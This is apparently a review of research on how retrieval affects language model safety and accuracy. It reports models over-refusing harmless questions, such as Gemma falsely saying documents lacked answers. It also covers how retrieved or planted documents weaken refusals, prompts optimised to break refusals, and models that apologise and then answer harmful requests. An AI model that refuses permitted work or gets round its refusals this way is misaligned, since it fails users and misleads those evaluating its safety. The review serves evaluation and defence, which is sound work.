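The overall rate hardly changed for three models, for different reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely helped with harmful requests in any condition, though the rate at which it did so roughly tripled. Zephyr, a version of Mistral with its safety alignment removed, already refused few requests.

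Gemma looked safe because it was bad at using documents. An and colleagues tested the models on 445 harmless questions, supplying documents that contained the answers. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often with the incorrect explanation that the documents lacked the information. The other ten models answered between 63.6% and 77.8% correctly and refused at most 4.7%. An operator who chose Gemma for its low rate of unsafe responses could lose that protection by upgrading to a version that uses documents better.

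A test of harmful requests also needs harmless questions. If a system refuses both, its refusals are weak evidence that it recognises danger.

### When the documents contain the answer

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the documents themselves instead of using a search step. Five small open models answered 346 harmful questions in four conditions: without documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. Three automated judges voted on whether each response was unsafe.

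All five models gave the most unsafe responses when the answer was in the documents and the fewest with random documents. With on-topic documents, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Ministral-3 gave unsafe responses at about the same rate as without documents, or a lower one. The rate rose slightly for Phi-4 and more clearly for Qwen-2.5.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured how often a response contained the specific information the question asked for. A high score is bad because that information is dangerous.

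| Model | No documents | Answer in documents | On-topic documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These scores are generally higher than the rates of unsafe responses because the judges rated some responses safe even though they contained the information. The scores can also miss harm. Qwen's score rose by only 1.4 points with on-topic documents, although the judges found clearly more unsafe responses. This may be because Qwen supplied dangerous material other than the expected answer.

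The effect of retrieval on a real system depends on how often the search finds the dangerous answer. Let $o$ be the share of harmful requests for which it does, and assume that it finds on-topic documents for the rest. If $a_{\text{none}}$, $a_{\text{oracle}}$ and $a_{\text{topic}}$ are the scores in the first three columns, retrieval reveals more dangerous information when

$$o > \frac{a_{\text{none}} - a_{\text{topic}}}{a_{\text{oracle}} - a_{\text{topic}}}$$

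For Gemma-3, the threshold is $(25.7 - 8.7)/(74.9 - 8.7)$, or about 26%. It is about 10% for Ministral and 6% for Llama. Phi and Qwen reveal more with retrieval at any value of $o$, though the differences with on-topic documents are small (8 of the 346 questions for Phi).

In the experiment by An and colleagues, 5.3% of the document sets were unsafe. At that share, Gemma-3 and Ministral would reveal less dangerous information with retrieval than without it, and Llama would reveal about the same amount. This estimate is rough because the share comes from other questions and the scores measure information, not harm. Still, it suggests the same model could be safer when it retrieves from a company's leave policy than when it has no documents, and much less safe when it retrieves from a library of weapons manuals.

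### Where the two experiments disagree

Both experiments show that a safety test without documents can't replace a test with them. The two kinds of test partly agree on which models are safest. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Phi and Llama gave the fewest unsafe responses both without documents and when the documents contained the answer. Qwen, however, was third safest without documents and least safe with either documents that contained the answer or on-topic documents.

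Studies disagree most about the effect of documents that don't contain the answer. An and colleagues found that nine of eleven models gave more unsafe responses when given safe documents, though the rise for Claude was tiny. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found such a rise in only two of five models. The choice of questions may partly explain the difference, because *RAG-Safety-Bench* leaves out requests to write harmful content and requests for professional advice, so most of its questions need a specific fact. A model can write a misleading speech from almost any document on the subject, but it can't give a fact that neither it nor the document contains.

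If long inputs alone weakened refusals, random documents should have done so too, but the models became safer with them. The models were also told to answer only from the random documents, so that instruction can't be the whole cause either.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also expected that models better at using documents for harmless questions would extract more dangerous information. Instead, the correlation was negative (−0.70). With only five models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in five, so it is little evidence that capable models are safer.

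### Unwilling or unable to answer

A model may refuse a request because it classifies the request as dangerous or because it lacks the information to answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a language model to separate these cases. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common when the model was given on-topic documents, and more common still when it was given random ones.

In one example, when Phi had no documents, it declined a question because the subject was dangerous and suggested where to find help. When given documents about gardening, it declined the same question because the documents didn't cover it. Both responses are safe, but the second gives no reason to expect a refusal once someone adds a relevant document to the corpus. A test with unanswerable questions would count the second response as a correct abstention, so one response could earn credit for both caution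 and safety.

The oracle condition reduces this ambiguity. The documents contain at least part of the answer, so a refusal is much more likely to reflect unwillingness than missing information.

Refusal counts can also be wrong because models sometimes apologise and then answer anyway. Two people checked 100 responses that a language model had classified as refusals, and each agreed with it about 85% of the time. In almost every disagreement, they thought the response wasn't a refusal, because the model being tested had apologised for not having the right documents and then answered from its own knowledge. Qwen refused one question outright without documents, but answered it in this way when given on-topic documents. An evaluator who searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would have recorded both responses as safe.

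### How much the judges disagree

The three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* were Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. Cohen's kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two. Their overall rates looked similar, while their rates for particular subjects were often very different:

| Subject of the question | Flagged by LlamaGuard | Flagged by ShieldGemma | Flagged by WildGuard |
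|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, so it isn't surprising that it flags little fraud. A bank that tested its assistant only with ShieldGemma could conclude that the assistant almost never helps with scams. An operator needs a judge that covers the harms likely to arise in its product.

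Despite these differences, the judges showed broadly the same pattern across the four conditions, so the direction of an effect is more credible than its size. This agreement supports An and colleagues' finding that retrieval raised the rate of unsafe responses in most models, but not the exact figure of 9.2%, which depends on a single judge.

As with support labels, a judge's errors can differ between conditions, so people need to check a sample from each. Llama-3-8B refused nearly every harmful question without documents, and a plain refusal is easy to label. With documents, it wrote more about sensitive subjects, and a judge could mistake a harmless summary for dangerous help. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found the opposite error too, in which responses that gave the dangerous information were not flagged. Some of these responses claimed to be for educational purposes only.

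Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, tested how several scoring methods responded to such disclaimers. They added safety warnings to harmful responses without changing the harmful content. The warnings cut the average harm score by more than half under StrongREJECT, a widely used method.

Experts also disagree about harm. Three doctoral candidates scored responses to 173 high-risk scientific questions. Their agreement on overall harmfulness was 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher when they scored narrower questions separately, at 0.81 for whether someone could carry out the instructions and 0.77 for whether a response added to what was already public. Separate scores may be more reliable because a rater doesn't have to weigh a detailed but minor danger against a vague but catastrophic one.

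### Search agents

A search agent decides whether to search, writes its own queries and can search again after reading the results. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) compared such agents to plain retrieval, which always searched for the user's exact request. Both searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows the share of harmful responses to 313 requests from the StrongREJECT test set.

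| Model | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

With the Qwen models, the agents were safer than plain retrieval, probably because they could choose not to search. The 14B agent was about as safe as the model without retrieval. But training the 7B agent only to answer factual questions correctly raised its rate of unsafe answers from 27.3% to 36.3%. An operator who improves a search agent's accuracy should therefore test its safety again.

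On this test, harmful responses were most common when the agent had written an unsafe search query. That doesn't prove the query caused the response, since an especially dangerous request could lead to both. When Zhan and colleagues blocked unsafe queries, the trained agent's rate of harmful responses fell only from 36.3% to 31.1%. Removing unsafe documents lowered it only to 35.2%, which agrees with the finding that Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses mostly followed safe documents.

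Training for safety and accuracy together worked much better. The 7B agent's rate of harmful responses fell to 0.2%, while its accuracy on trivia questions stayed at 54.9%. It searched for only 4.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 68.6% after training for accuracy alone. The 7B result shows that retrieval doesn't have to make a model much less safe. However, a 3B agent trained the same way had a harmful response rate of 15.0%, so the method may not work equally well for every model.

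### Wikipedia, the open web and pages that warn against harm

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested five models and found that access to Wikipedia reduced refusals of harmful requests about as much as access to the open web, which contains more dangerous material. On one set of requests, the average refusal rate was 97% without retrieval, 80% with Wikipedia, and 78% or 83% with the web, depending on the agent software. On another set, the rates were 84%, 63%, and 60% or 61%.

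Not all of the answers that replaced refusals were harmful. On a safety scale from 1 to 5, average scores fell from 4.9 to 4.5 on one set and from 4.5 to 4.0 on the other when the models used Wikipedia. Instructions to consider safety before searching and answering recovered some of the lost refusals. With one web agent, they raised the average refusal rate on the second set from 60% to 75%, still below the 84% without retrieval.

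Yu and colleagues also measured stereotyping, a harm that tests using dangerous requests would miss. On one set of questions designed to reveal bias, access to Wikipedia lowered the average score from 4.4 to 3.1 out of 5, where a lower score means more stereotyped answers. By contrast, web access did not significantly change Llama-3.2-3B's safety score on 250 harmless prompts.

In these experiments the agent wrote its own queries, so differences could come from the search, the documents or the agent's instructions. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, instead controlled which pages the models saw. They paired harmful requests with real, unaltered web pages and tested eight open models. Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised harmful compliance by 25% on average, compared with no page. The effect was strongest when the page was closely related to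 the request.

This is closer to what An and colleagues found than to the mixed results with on-topic documents in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. One possible reason is that Nawal and colleagues scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, which can capture partial help that a safe/unsafe label would miss. Their request also told the model to answer based on the page, which presents a dangerous question as a reading task. An operator who filters out dangerous pages may still let through others that weaken refusals.

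### Newer models and research products

Li and colleagues tested 31 systems on 2,400 hazardous scientific questions. They included deep research agents, which search many sources before writing a long answer. Each response received a score of

$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

where $H$ is the severity of the request from 1 to 5, and $R$ is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. $E$ measures how readily someone could carry out the response, and $N$ how much it adds to public knowledge, both from 1 to 4.

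| System | Refused | Average score, answered requests | Average score, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 82.2% | 3.37 | 0.60 |
| o3 Deep Research | 45.0% | 2.93 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 2.33 | 0.97 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 63.1% | 3.01 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64.9% | 2.80 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B with DeerFlow | 52.5% | 1.43 | 0.66 |

The research version of o3 refused far fewer requests. Gemini's research version refused slightly more, but the answers it gave were more harmful on average. Counting only refusals would have missed this increase in harm.

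One of the Gemini figures must be wrong, though. Since a refusal scores 0, the average over all requests should equal the share of requests answered times the average score for those answered. For Gemini Deep Research this is $0.369 \times 3.01$, or about 1.11, far below the published 1.86. The same calculation gives nearly the published value for the other systems in the table. With 1.11 in place of 1.86, research agents would score 25% higher than standard models on average, instead of the published 32%. Gemini would still score higher with the research tools than without them, but only slightly.

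Qwen seems to have become safer with DeerFlow, an open-source research framework, but this may be because it could no longer do the task, as with Gemma-7B. Its average for $E$ was 1.02, almost the lowest possible, and it refused 88.3% of the harmless questions in a separate set, up from 16.8%.

These comparisons don't isolate retrieval. A research product can differ from the model it is paired with in its planning, instructions and training, as well as its access to documents. The test also included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 only in their standard form. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. As a result, the best-controlled evidence comes from small open models, and there is much less evidence about the systems most people use. The providers could run the same four conditions on their own models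 and publish the results.

### Documents that mislead

Retrieval can also do harm when the user's question is innocent. A passage may be out of date, contradict another passage, distract from the question or be false. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested one version of this problem in *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP*. Their corpus consisted of worked examples for tasks such as finding drug side effects in a text, and they deliberately mislabeled some of them.

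The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. A perfect score is 100.

| Task | No retrieval | Correct labels | 20% wrong | 80% wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding drug side effects (ADE) | 26.8 | 45.7 | 45.1 | 30.1 | 40.0 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows (BioNLI) | 63.2 | 91.2 | 87.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
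| Predicting biomedical links (Hetionet) | 78.5 | 90.4 | 94.8 | 85.3 | 76.6 |
| Classifying social factors in health (SDoH) | 74.7 | 81.4 | 75.5 | 13.3 | 0 |

Retrieval with correct labels helped on all four tasks, and most of the benefit often remained when 20% of the labels were wrong. When every label was wrong, the models did worse than without retrieval on only three of the eight datasets. On one of these, SDoH, the score fell to 0, which suggests that the model consistently copied the wrong labels.

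Wrong examples could still help because they showed the model what form its answer should take. On a classification dataset called SemClass, the score was 77.7 with every label wrong but only 6.8 when Li and colleagues removed the labels and left only the text. The experiment therefore measures both how well models copy a format and whether false information misleads them. A false passage about a medicine offers no such benefit to someone who asks about the dose, so we can probably infer little about that case from these results.

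The scores also don't fall at a constant rate as errors increase. A straight line between the SDoH scores for all-correct and all-wrong labels would give about 65 at 20% wrong and 16 at 80% wrong, but the measured scores were 75.5 and 13.3. An operator who expects a tenth of the corpus to be wrong should test with about a tenth wrong, because an estimate from the two extremes could be very inaccurate.

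Models were also poor at recognising when retrieved examples hurt their answers. They scored 0% on this measure on two of the eight datasets and above 30% on only one. Having GPT-4 correct the examples beforehand raised the BioNLI score from 58.5 to 72.8, still well below the 91.2 with correct labels. This remedy depends on GPT-4 being more accurate than the corpus, which it may not be for specialised or recent information.

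### Testing for false and outdated passages

A more direct test would take questions that the model answers correctly without documents, add a false passage to each, like the altered one about "Anne Archer" from Setiawan, and count how many answers became wrong. Adding true passages to questions the model gets wrong would show how many answers retrieval corrects. If true passages raised accuracy by 10 points and false ones lowered it by 40, retrieval would improve accuracy overall only when fewer than a fifth of the questions received false passages. That limit would be lower if the new errors were more dangerous than the old ones.

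If the corpus is older than the model's training data, retrieval may replace a current answer with an old one. But the ungrounded model has outdated knowledge too, so a tester could compare the model with and without retrieval on questions whose answers have changed, supplying the old passage, the new one or both. When both are supplied, the tester can check whether the answer uses the newer passage or at least mentions the conflict.

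The effect of distracting material needs to be tested with realistic search results. Irrelevant passages made some medical answers worse in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but distracting material doesn't always lower performance. When Li and colleagues filled the corpus with examples from other tasks, the score for drug side effects fell from 26.8 to 10.1, while the score for social factors rose from 74.7 to 83.9.

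### When someone rewords the question

Rewording a question can change how an ungrounded model interprets it, but in a retrieval system it can also change which passages the search finds, and therefore the answer. Yu and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues (2025), who found that small changes in formality or grammar can worsen both the search and the answer.

An and colleagues optimised prompts to break a model's refusals while holding the retrieved documents fixed. When the system then searched with the new wording, it could retrieve different documents, and the prompts worked less often. The change in documents reduced harm in this case, but an operator can't count on that.

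To measure how much retrieval makes answers depend on wording, a tester can ask each question in several wordings, with and without retrieval, and compare how often the answers disagree. Repeating the test with the same passages for every wording shows how much of the disagreement comes from the search. The tester should also ask the question several times in identical words, since a model with a random element may change its answer anyway. An average over all the wordings could hide the fact that a system gives the right dose to someone who writes formally and the wrong one to someone who makes spelling mistakes.

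Many systems reword the query before searching. Yu and colleagues tested this with an agent built on Llama-3.2-3B. On a separate test of search quality, better queries raised the share of relevant documents among the top five results from 16.8% to 49.7%. The agent's safety scores often improved slightly but remained worse than without retrieval. Better queries may reduce errors from bad passages, but they didn't solve the problem of harmful requests.

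### Planted documents and hidden instructions

Anyone who can publish a page that the system searches, or add a file to its corpus, may be able to plant a false claim or instructions for the model. Without retrieval, the model reads no outside documents when it answers. Its training data could contain planted material, but a page published after training can't change the answer. When answers with and without retrieval are compared, the baseline for attacks through retrieved documents is therefore zero, and any successful attack counts against retrieval.

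The probability of success has two parts:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If the search returns a planted document for 2% of questions and the model follows it in 30% of those cases, 0.6% of answers are affected. Reporting the two rates separately shows whether it would help more to improve the search or to use a model that follows planted documents less often. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) studies one way models follow planted material, which is endorsing manipulated web content. For hidden instructions, the tester would count how often the system does something the user didn't ask for.

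An and colleagues assumed a controlled corpus, so their rates don't include this risk. Indira Saravanan and Fraser note that their oracle condition could represent either a planted document or ordinary dangerous material that nobody had removed. That condition measures what happens after the document reaches the model, but not how likely the document is to reach it.

A low average rate of changed answers can be misleading because an attacker chooses the target. A planted page about one medicine might affect almost every question about that medicine and still change very few answers overall. The tester should report the rate for the targeted questions as well as for all questions. The tester should also try defences on ordinary documents, since a filter that blocks many legitimate pages could remove the benefit of retrieval.

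If none of 300 independent attack attempts succeeds, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is still about 1%, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. That limit applies only to attempts like those in the test, and a real attacker can keep trying new ones.

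## Audits of products in use

Most people meet retrieval in a finished product, such as a chatbot with web search or the summary above a page of search results. Outsiders usually can't switch off the product's retrieval or see which passages the model received, but they can audit it. They ask it a fixed set of questions, save the answers and the pages it cites, and have people or an automated judge grade them. This tests the product as people use it, including the faults of its search, model and instructions. An audit seldom shows which part caused a fault, or how the model would have answered without documents.

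### Four search engines in 2023

The TREC support scores come from an early audit of this kind. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to each of four products that answered with citations. The queries included old Google searches, essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam and questions from an online forum. They submitted some of the forum questions as soon as people posted them, so that no engine could copy the discussion. 34 annotators graded the answers against the cited pages.

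| Product | Sentences with full support | Citations that support their sentence | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Without YouChat, the average would have been much higher, with 65% of sentences fully supported. Yet the annotators found YouChat's answers the most useful and Bing Chat's the least useful. Bing Chat often copied its sources closely, even when they didn't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

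Liu and colleagues left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither gave citations at the time, so both would have scored badly. The audit therefore has no ungrounded product to compare against. It also measured whether a reader could verify the answers, not whether they were true. The four products audited date from early 2023, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

### Google's summaries in 2026

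Google's Gemini model writes AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results and reach more than two billion people. Two audits in 2026 checked these summaries against the pages they cite and got very different results.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April and received 7,583 Overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages that the Overview cited. It classed 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. The pages didn't mention 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. In 41.9% of the Overviews, every claim had support.

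The 11% could be too high, because the software didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather figures also failed the check because the forecast had changed by the time the software read the page. The 11% could also be too low. People checked only 40 of the claims that the judge had accepted, and found its labels too generous on two. Accepted claims make up 89% of the total, so if 5% of them lacked support, the rate of unsupported claims would rise by more than 4 points.

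*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. In September 2026, Google returned an Overview for 96.4% of them. One Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

A classifier called HallOumi judged 12,175 cited statements and found that the pages supported only 47.1%. It was stricter than people, though. In a sample of 100 statements, people judged that 67 had support. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67, and it rejected 30 of the other 33. Its specificity is therefore 76.1% and its sensitivity 90.9%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an unsupported share of

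$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{0.529 + 0.761 - 1}{0.761 + 0.909 - 1} \approx 43.3\%$$

This leaves 56.7% with support, the corrected figure that Agnoli and colleagues report. The 95% confidence interval is wide (45.3% to 68.6%), but even its upper end is far below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found.

Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Just over half of the trending searches were about sport, and only 74 of the resulting Overviews concerned health. The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described complicated situations. The studies also used different rules for support. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the Overview, while Agnoli and colleagues seem to have required it from a page cited for the statement being checked. Neither 11% nor 43% is therefore a general rate of unsupported claims in AI Overviews, and a trend line through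 the two would be meaningless.

Whether Overviews cite better sources than the search results depends on how far down the page a reader would have gone. Xu and colleagues found the cited sites more credible on average than the whole first page of results (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but slightly less credible than the top three results. Consistent with this, Agnoli and colleagues found cited pages slightly worse than the top five results on four of six quality criteria.

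### Support and accuracy in health answers

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the content of the Overviews, using GPT-4.1 to apply the physicians' criteria. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the accuracy points and 21.6% of the completeness points. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content rather than errors. On 413 questions about possible emergencies, 94.9% of the Overviews recommended care with appropriate urgency.

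For each of 2,065 questions, the physicians had named at least one specific inaccurate or harmful statement to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made such a statement. A general check for factual errors missed many of these statements, since 93.4% of the Overviews it covered passed.

Support and accuracy were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. The 320 Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest (40.4% against 39.2% for accuracy and completeness together). Gemini may have answered mostly from its training and found sources afterwards. The pages may also have been poor or out of date, in which case following them closely wouldn't have made the answers more accurate.

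We can't treat the 320 Overviews as ungrounded answers, because Gemini may have retrieved pages it didn't cite. The Overviews also tended to answer longer and more complex questions. Agnoli and colleagues conclude that telling these explanations apart would require comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieval.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, compared AI Overviews with Featured Snippets, an older kind of search box that displays an extract from a web page. In results for 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy, they found medical safeguards in 11% of Overviews and 7% of Featured Snippets, so the lack of safeguards isn't peculiar to model-written text.

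### Legal research tools

Lawyers can pay for assistants that search a legal publisher's own database. LexisNexis promised that in its product "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". A citation can meet that promise and still link to a real case that doesn't support the claim.

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study, tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and compared them with GPT-4, a general-purpose model, on the same questions. The legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but still did so on 17% to 33% of the questions.

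This comparison would help a lawyer choose between a legal tool and GPT-4, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, which makes GPT-4 a reasonable match for it, but the publisher's instructions and processing may also differ. The other tools may run on different models. The web-search experiment by Fan and colleagues did hold the model fixed and found mixed results in law, but its models searched the open web instead of a curated legal database.

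### News assistants

For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news in 14 languages and graded the answers. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%, according to *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a summary by the broadcasting association AIB.

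Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so the overall 45% is misleading for people who use one of those three. An accurate answer can also count toward the 45% if its attribution is missing or wrong.

The study followed an earlier one by the BBC. The EBU reports improvements since then, but cautions that its results, which come from many broadcasters, aren't directly comparable with the BBC's.

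Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines* examined a narrower task, citing news articles. The tools were generally bad at declining questions they couldn't answer accurately. Some invented links, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. A licensing deal with a publisher didn't guarantee that a chatbot would cite that publisher's articles correctly.

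### Before and after web search

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, repeatedly tests leading chatbots on false claims in circulation. In August 2025 it used ten claims and wrote three prompts for each. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes them as an innocent question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it.

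NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots with those tested a year earlier, which declined to answer far more often. The last two rows below follow from its figures.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

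The chatbots repeated almost twice as many false claims, but they also debunked more. Part of the increase in false claims came from the chatbots answering more prompts. Among the prompts they answered, the share of false responses rose by about a third. NewsGuard (2025) also gives a failure rate that counts both false responses and refusals, which fell from 49% to 35%.

Whether the chatbots did better in 2024 or 2025 depends on how heavily false answers are penalized. If a debunking earns 1 point and a repeated falsehood loses $c$ points, as in the scoring rule for abstention, the chatbots scored $51 - 18c$ per 100 prompts in 2024 and $65 - 35c$ in 2025. The older, more cautious chatbots score higher whenever $c$ is above 0.82, which includes the case where a repeated falsehood does only as much harm as a debunking does good ($c = 1$).

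NewsGuard attributes the rise in false answers to web search and the unreliable pages it returned. That is plausible, but several other things changed during the year:

- Developers also made their chatbots answer more prompts instead of declining, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out.
- They replaced the underlying models with newer ones.
- NewsGuard used different claims, because it tests those spreading at the time.
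- Propagandists published more false pages. One pro-Russian network, Pravda, published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

Perplexity is a useful check on NewsGuard's explanation because it was already answering from web pages when Liu and colleagues audited it in 2023. According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, it debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated 46.67% of them a year later. The arrival of web search can't explain that change. Mistral's rate stayed at 36.67% over the same period.

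NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an average of just over 28% for January 2026. This round covered eleven chatbots and used a different set of ten claims, so the fall from 35% could reflect better products, easier claims or both.

### Chatbots and ordinary search links

In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR, the American public radio network, ran a test with a more practical baseline (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They turned 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran into 30 questions, half neutral and half leading, and put them to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

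In NPR's test, the chatbots debunked foreign propaganda narratives about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article drafted with AI, reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the narrative at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). On 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%), the only relevant links repeated the falsehood. The chatbots' failure rate is therefore 7% or about 25%, depending on whether partly correct answers count as failures.

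The comparison was lenient towards search links. A page of results passed if it contained one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, even though a user might have clicked on another. But one of the four search engines, Yandex, is Russian, and some of the narratives were Russian propaganda. If 12 of the 18 failures came from Yandex, the other engines failed on 6 of 90 pages, the same rate as the chatbots. Someone who doesn't use Yandex needs the results for each engine before drawing a conclusion.

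AI summaries in the search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the narrative, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually didn't. All the AI products in this test could use the web, so the gap between chatbots and summaries doesn't measure the effect of retrieval.

### Comparators

Most of these audits include a comparison of some kind, but only the legal study includes an ungrounded model.

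| Audit | Comparator |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 search engines | Each other |
| *Hallucination-Free?*, legal tools | GPT-4 without the publishers' tools |
| Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews | First-page search results, for source credibility |
| Agnoli and colleagues, health Overviews | Top five search results, for source choice and quality |
| Hu and colleagues, baby care and pregnancy | Featured Snippets |
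| EBU, news assistants | The earlier BBC study |
| NewsGuard, false claims | Chatbots a year earlier |
| NPR, propaganda | Ordinary search links |

An auditor could often get closer to comparing the same product with and without search. Where a developer sells access to the model behind its chatbot, the auditor can run the same questions on that model with search off, although it would lack the chatbot's hidden instructions. Google uses a custom version of Gemini for AI Overviews, so the company itself is best placed to run that comparison.

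An audit of a product with retrieval can show that it fails too often for some purpose, but not whether it would fail more or less often without retrieval. Showing that would require testing the same product both ways. A support rate of 57% for health answers is a good reason to distrust the citations, but Gemini's health advice without retrieval might be better or worse.

### Hard questions and everyday use

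Google objected to NPR's test because such questions are "rare". The failures still matter, but the failure rate on these questions isn't the rate across all the questions users ask. If one question in 1,000 contained a false claim of the kind NewsGuard tests, a 35% failure rate on those questions would produce 350 failures per million questions asked.

A third of NewsGuard's prompts are written as if by a propagandist. These are useful for testing safeguards, and NewsGuard argues that such people do use chatbots. But the average weights the three types of prompt equally, and there is no reason to think they are equally common in everyday use. Separate rates for each type would let an operator apply its own weights.

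Samples of real searches also have gaps. Trending searches leave out many rare questions, which may be harder to answer from the web. HealthBench questions are longer than most searches, but Agnoli and colleagues reached the same main conclusions when they repeated their analysis on 1,714 short questions with no preceding conversation, so length alone is less likely to explain the poor results.

HealthBench is also public, so leaked answers could have made the Overviews look better than they are. This is less of a worry when the scores are low than when they are high.

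The sample also depends on which searches the product answers. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches worded as questions and 9.5% of others. An auditor should report this coverage along with the failure rate, as with any system that can abstain.

### Updates and auditors' interests

An audit describes a product at one time, and reporting the results can change the product. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had gotten wrong, those questions stopped producing summaries. Google said it had already updated some responses. Anyone who repeated the test with the same questions would see an improvement, even if the products still failed on similar ones. An auditor can guard against this by keeping some questions secret until the next round.

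The web changes as well, but a published correction doesn't necessarily fix a chatbot's answers. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its own articles on them, and several models gave misinformation both times. NewsGuard notes that the user's location, subscription and earlier conversations can also change the results, so an auditor should record all of these along with the date.

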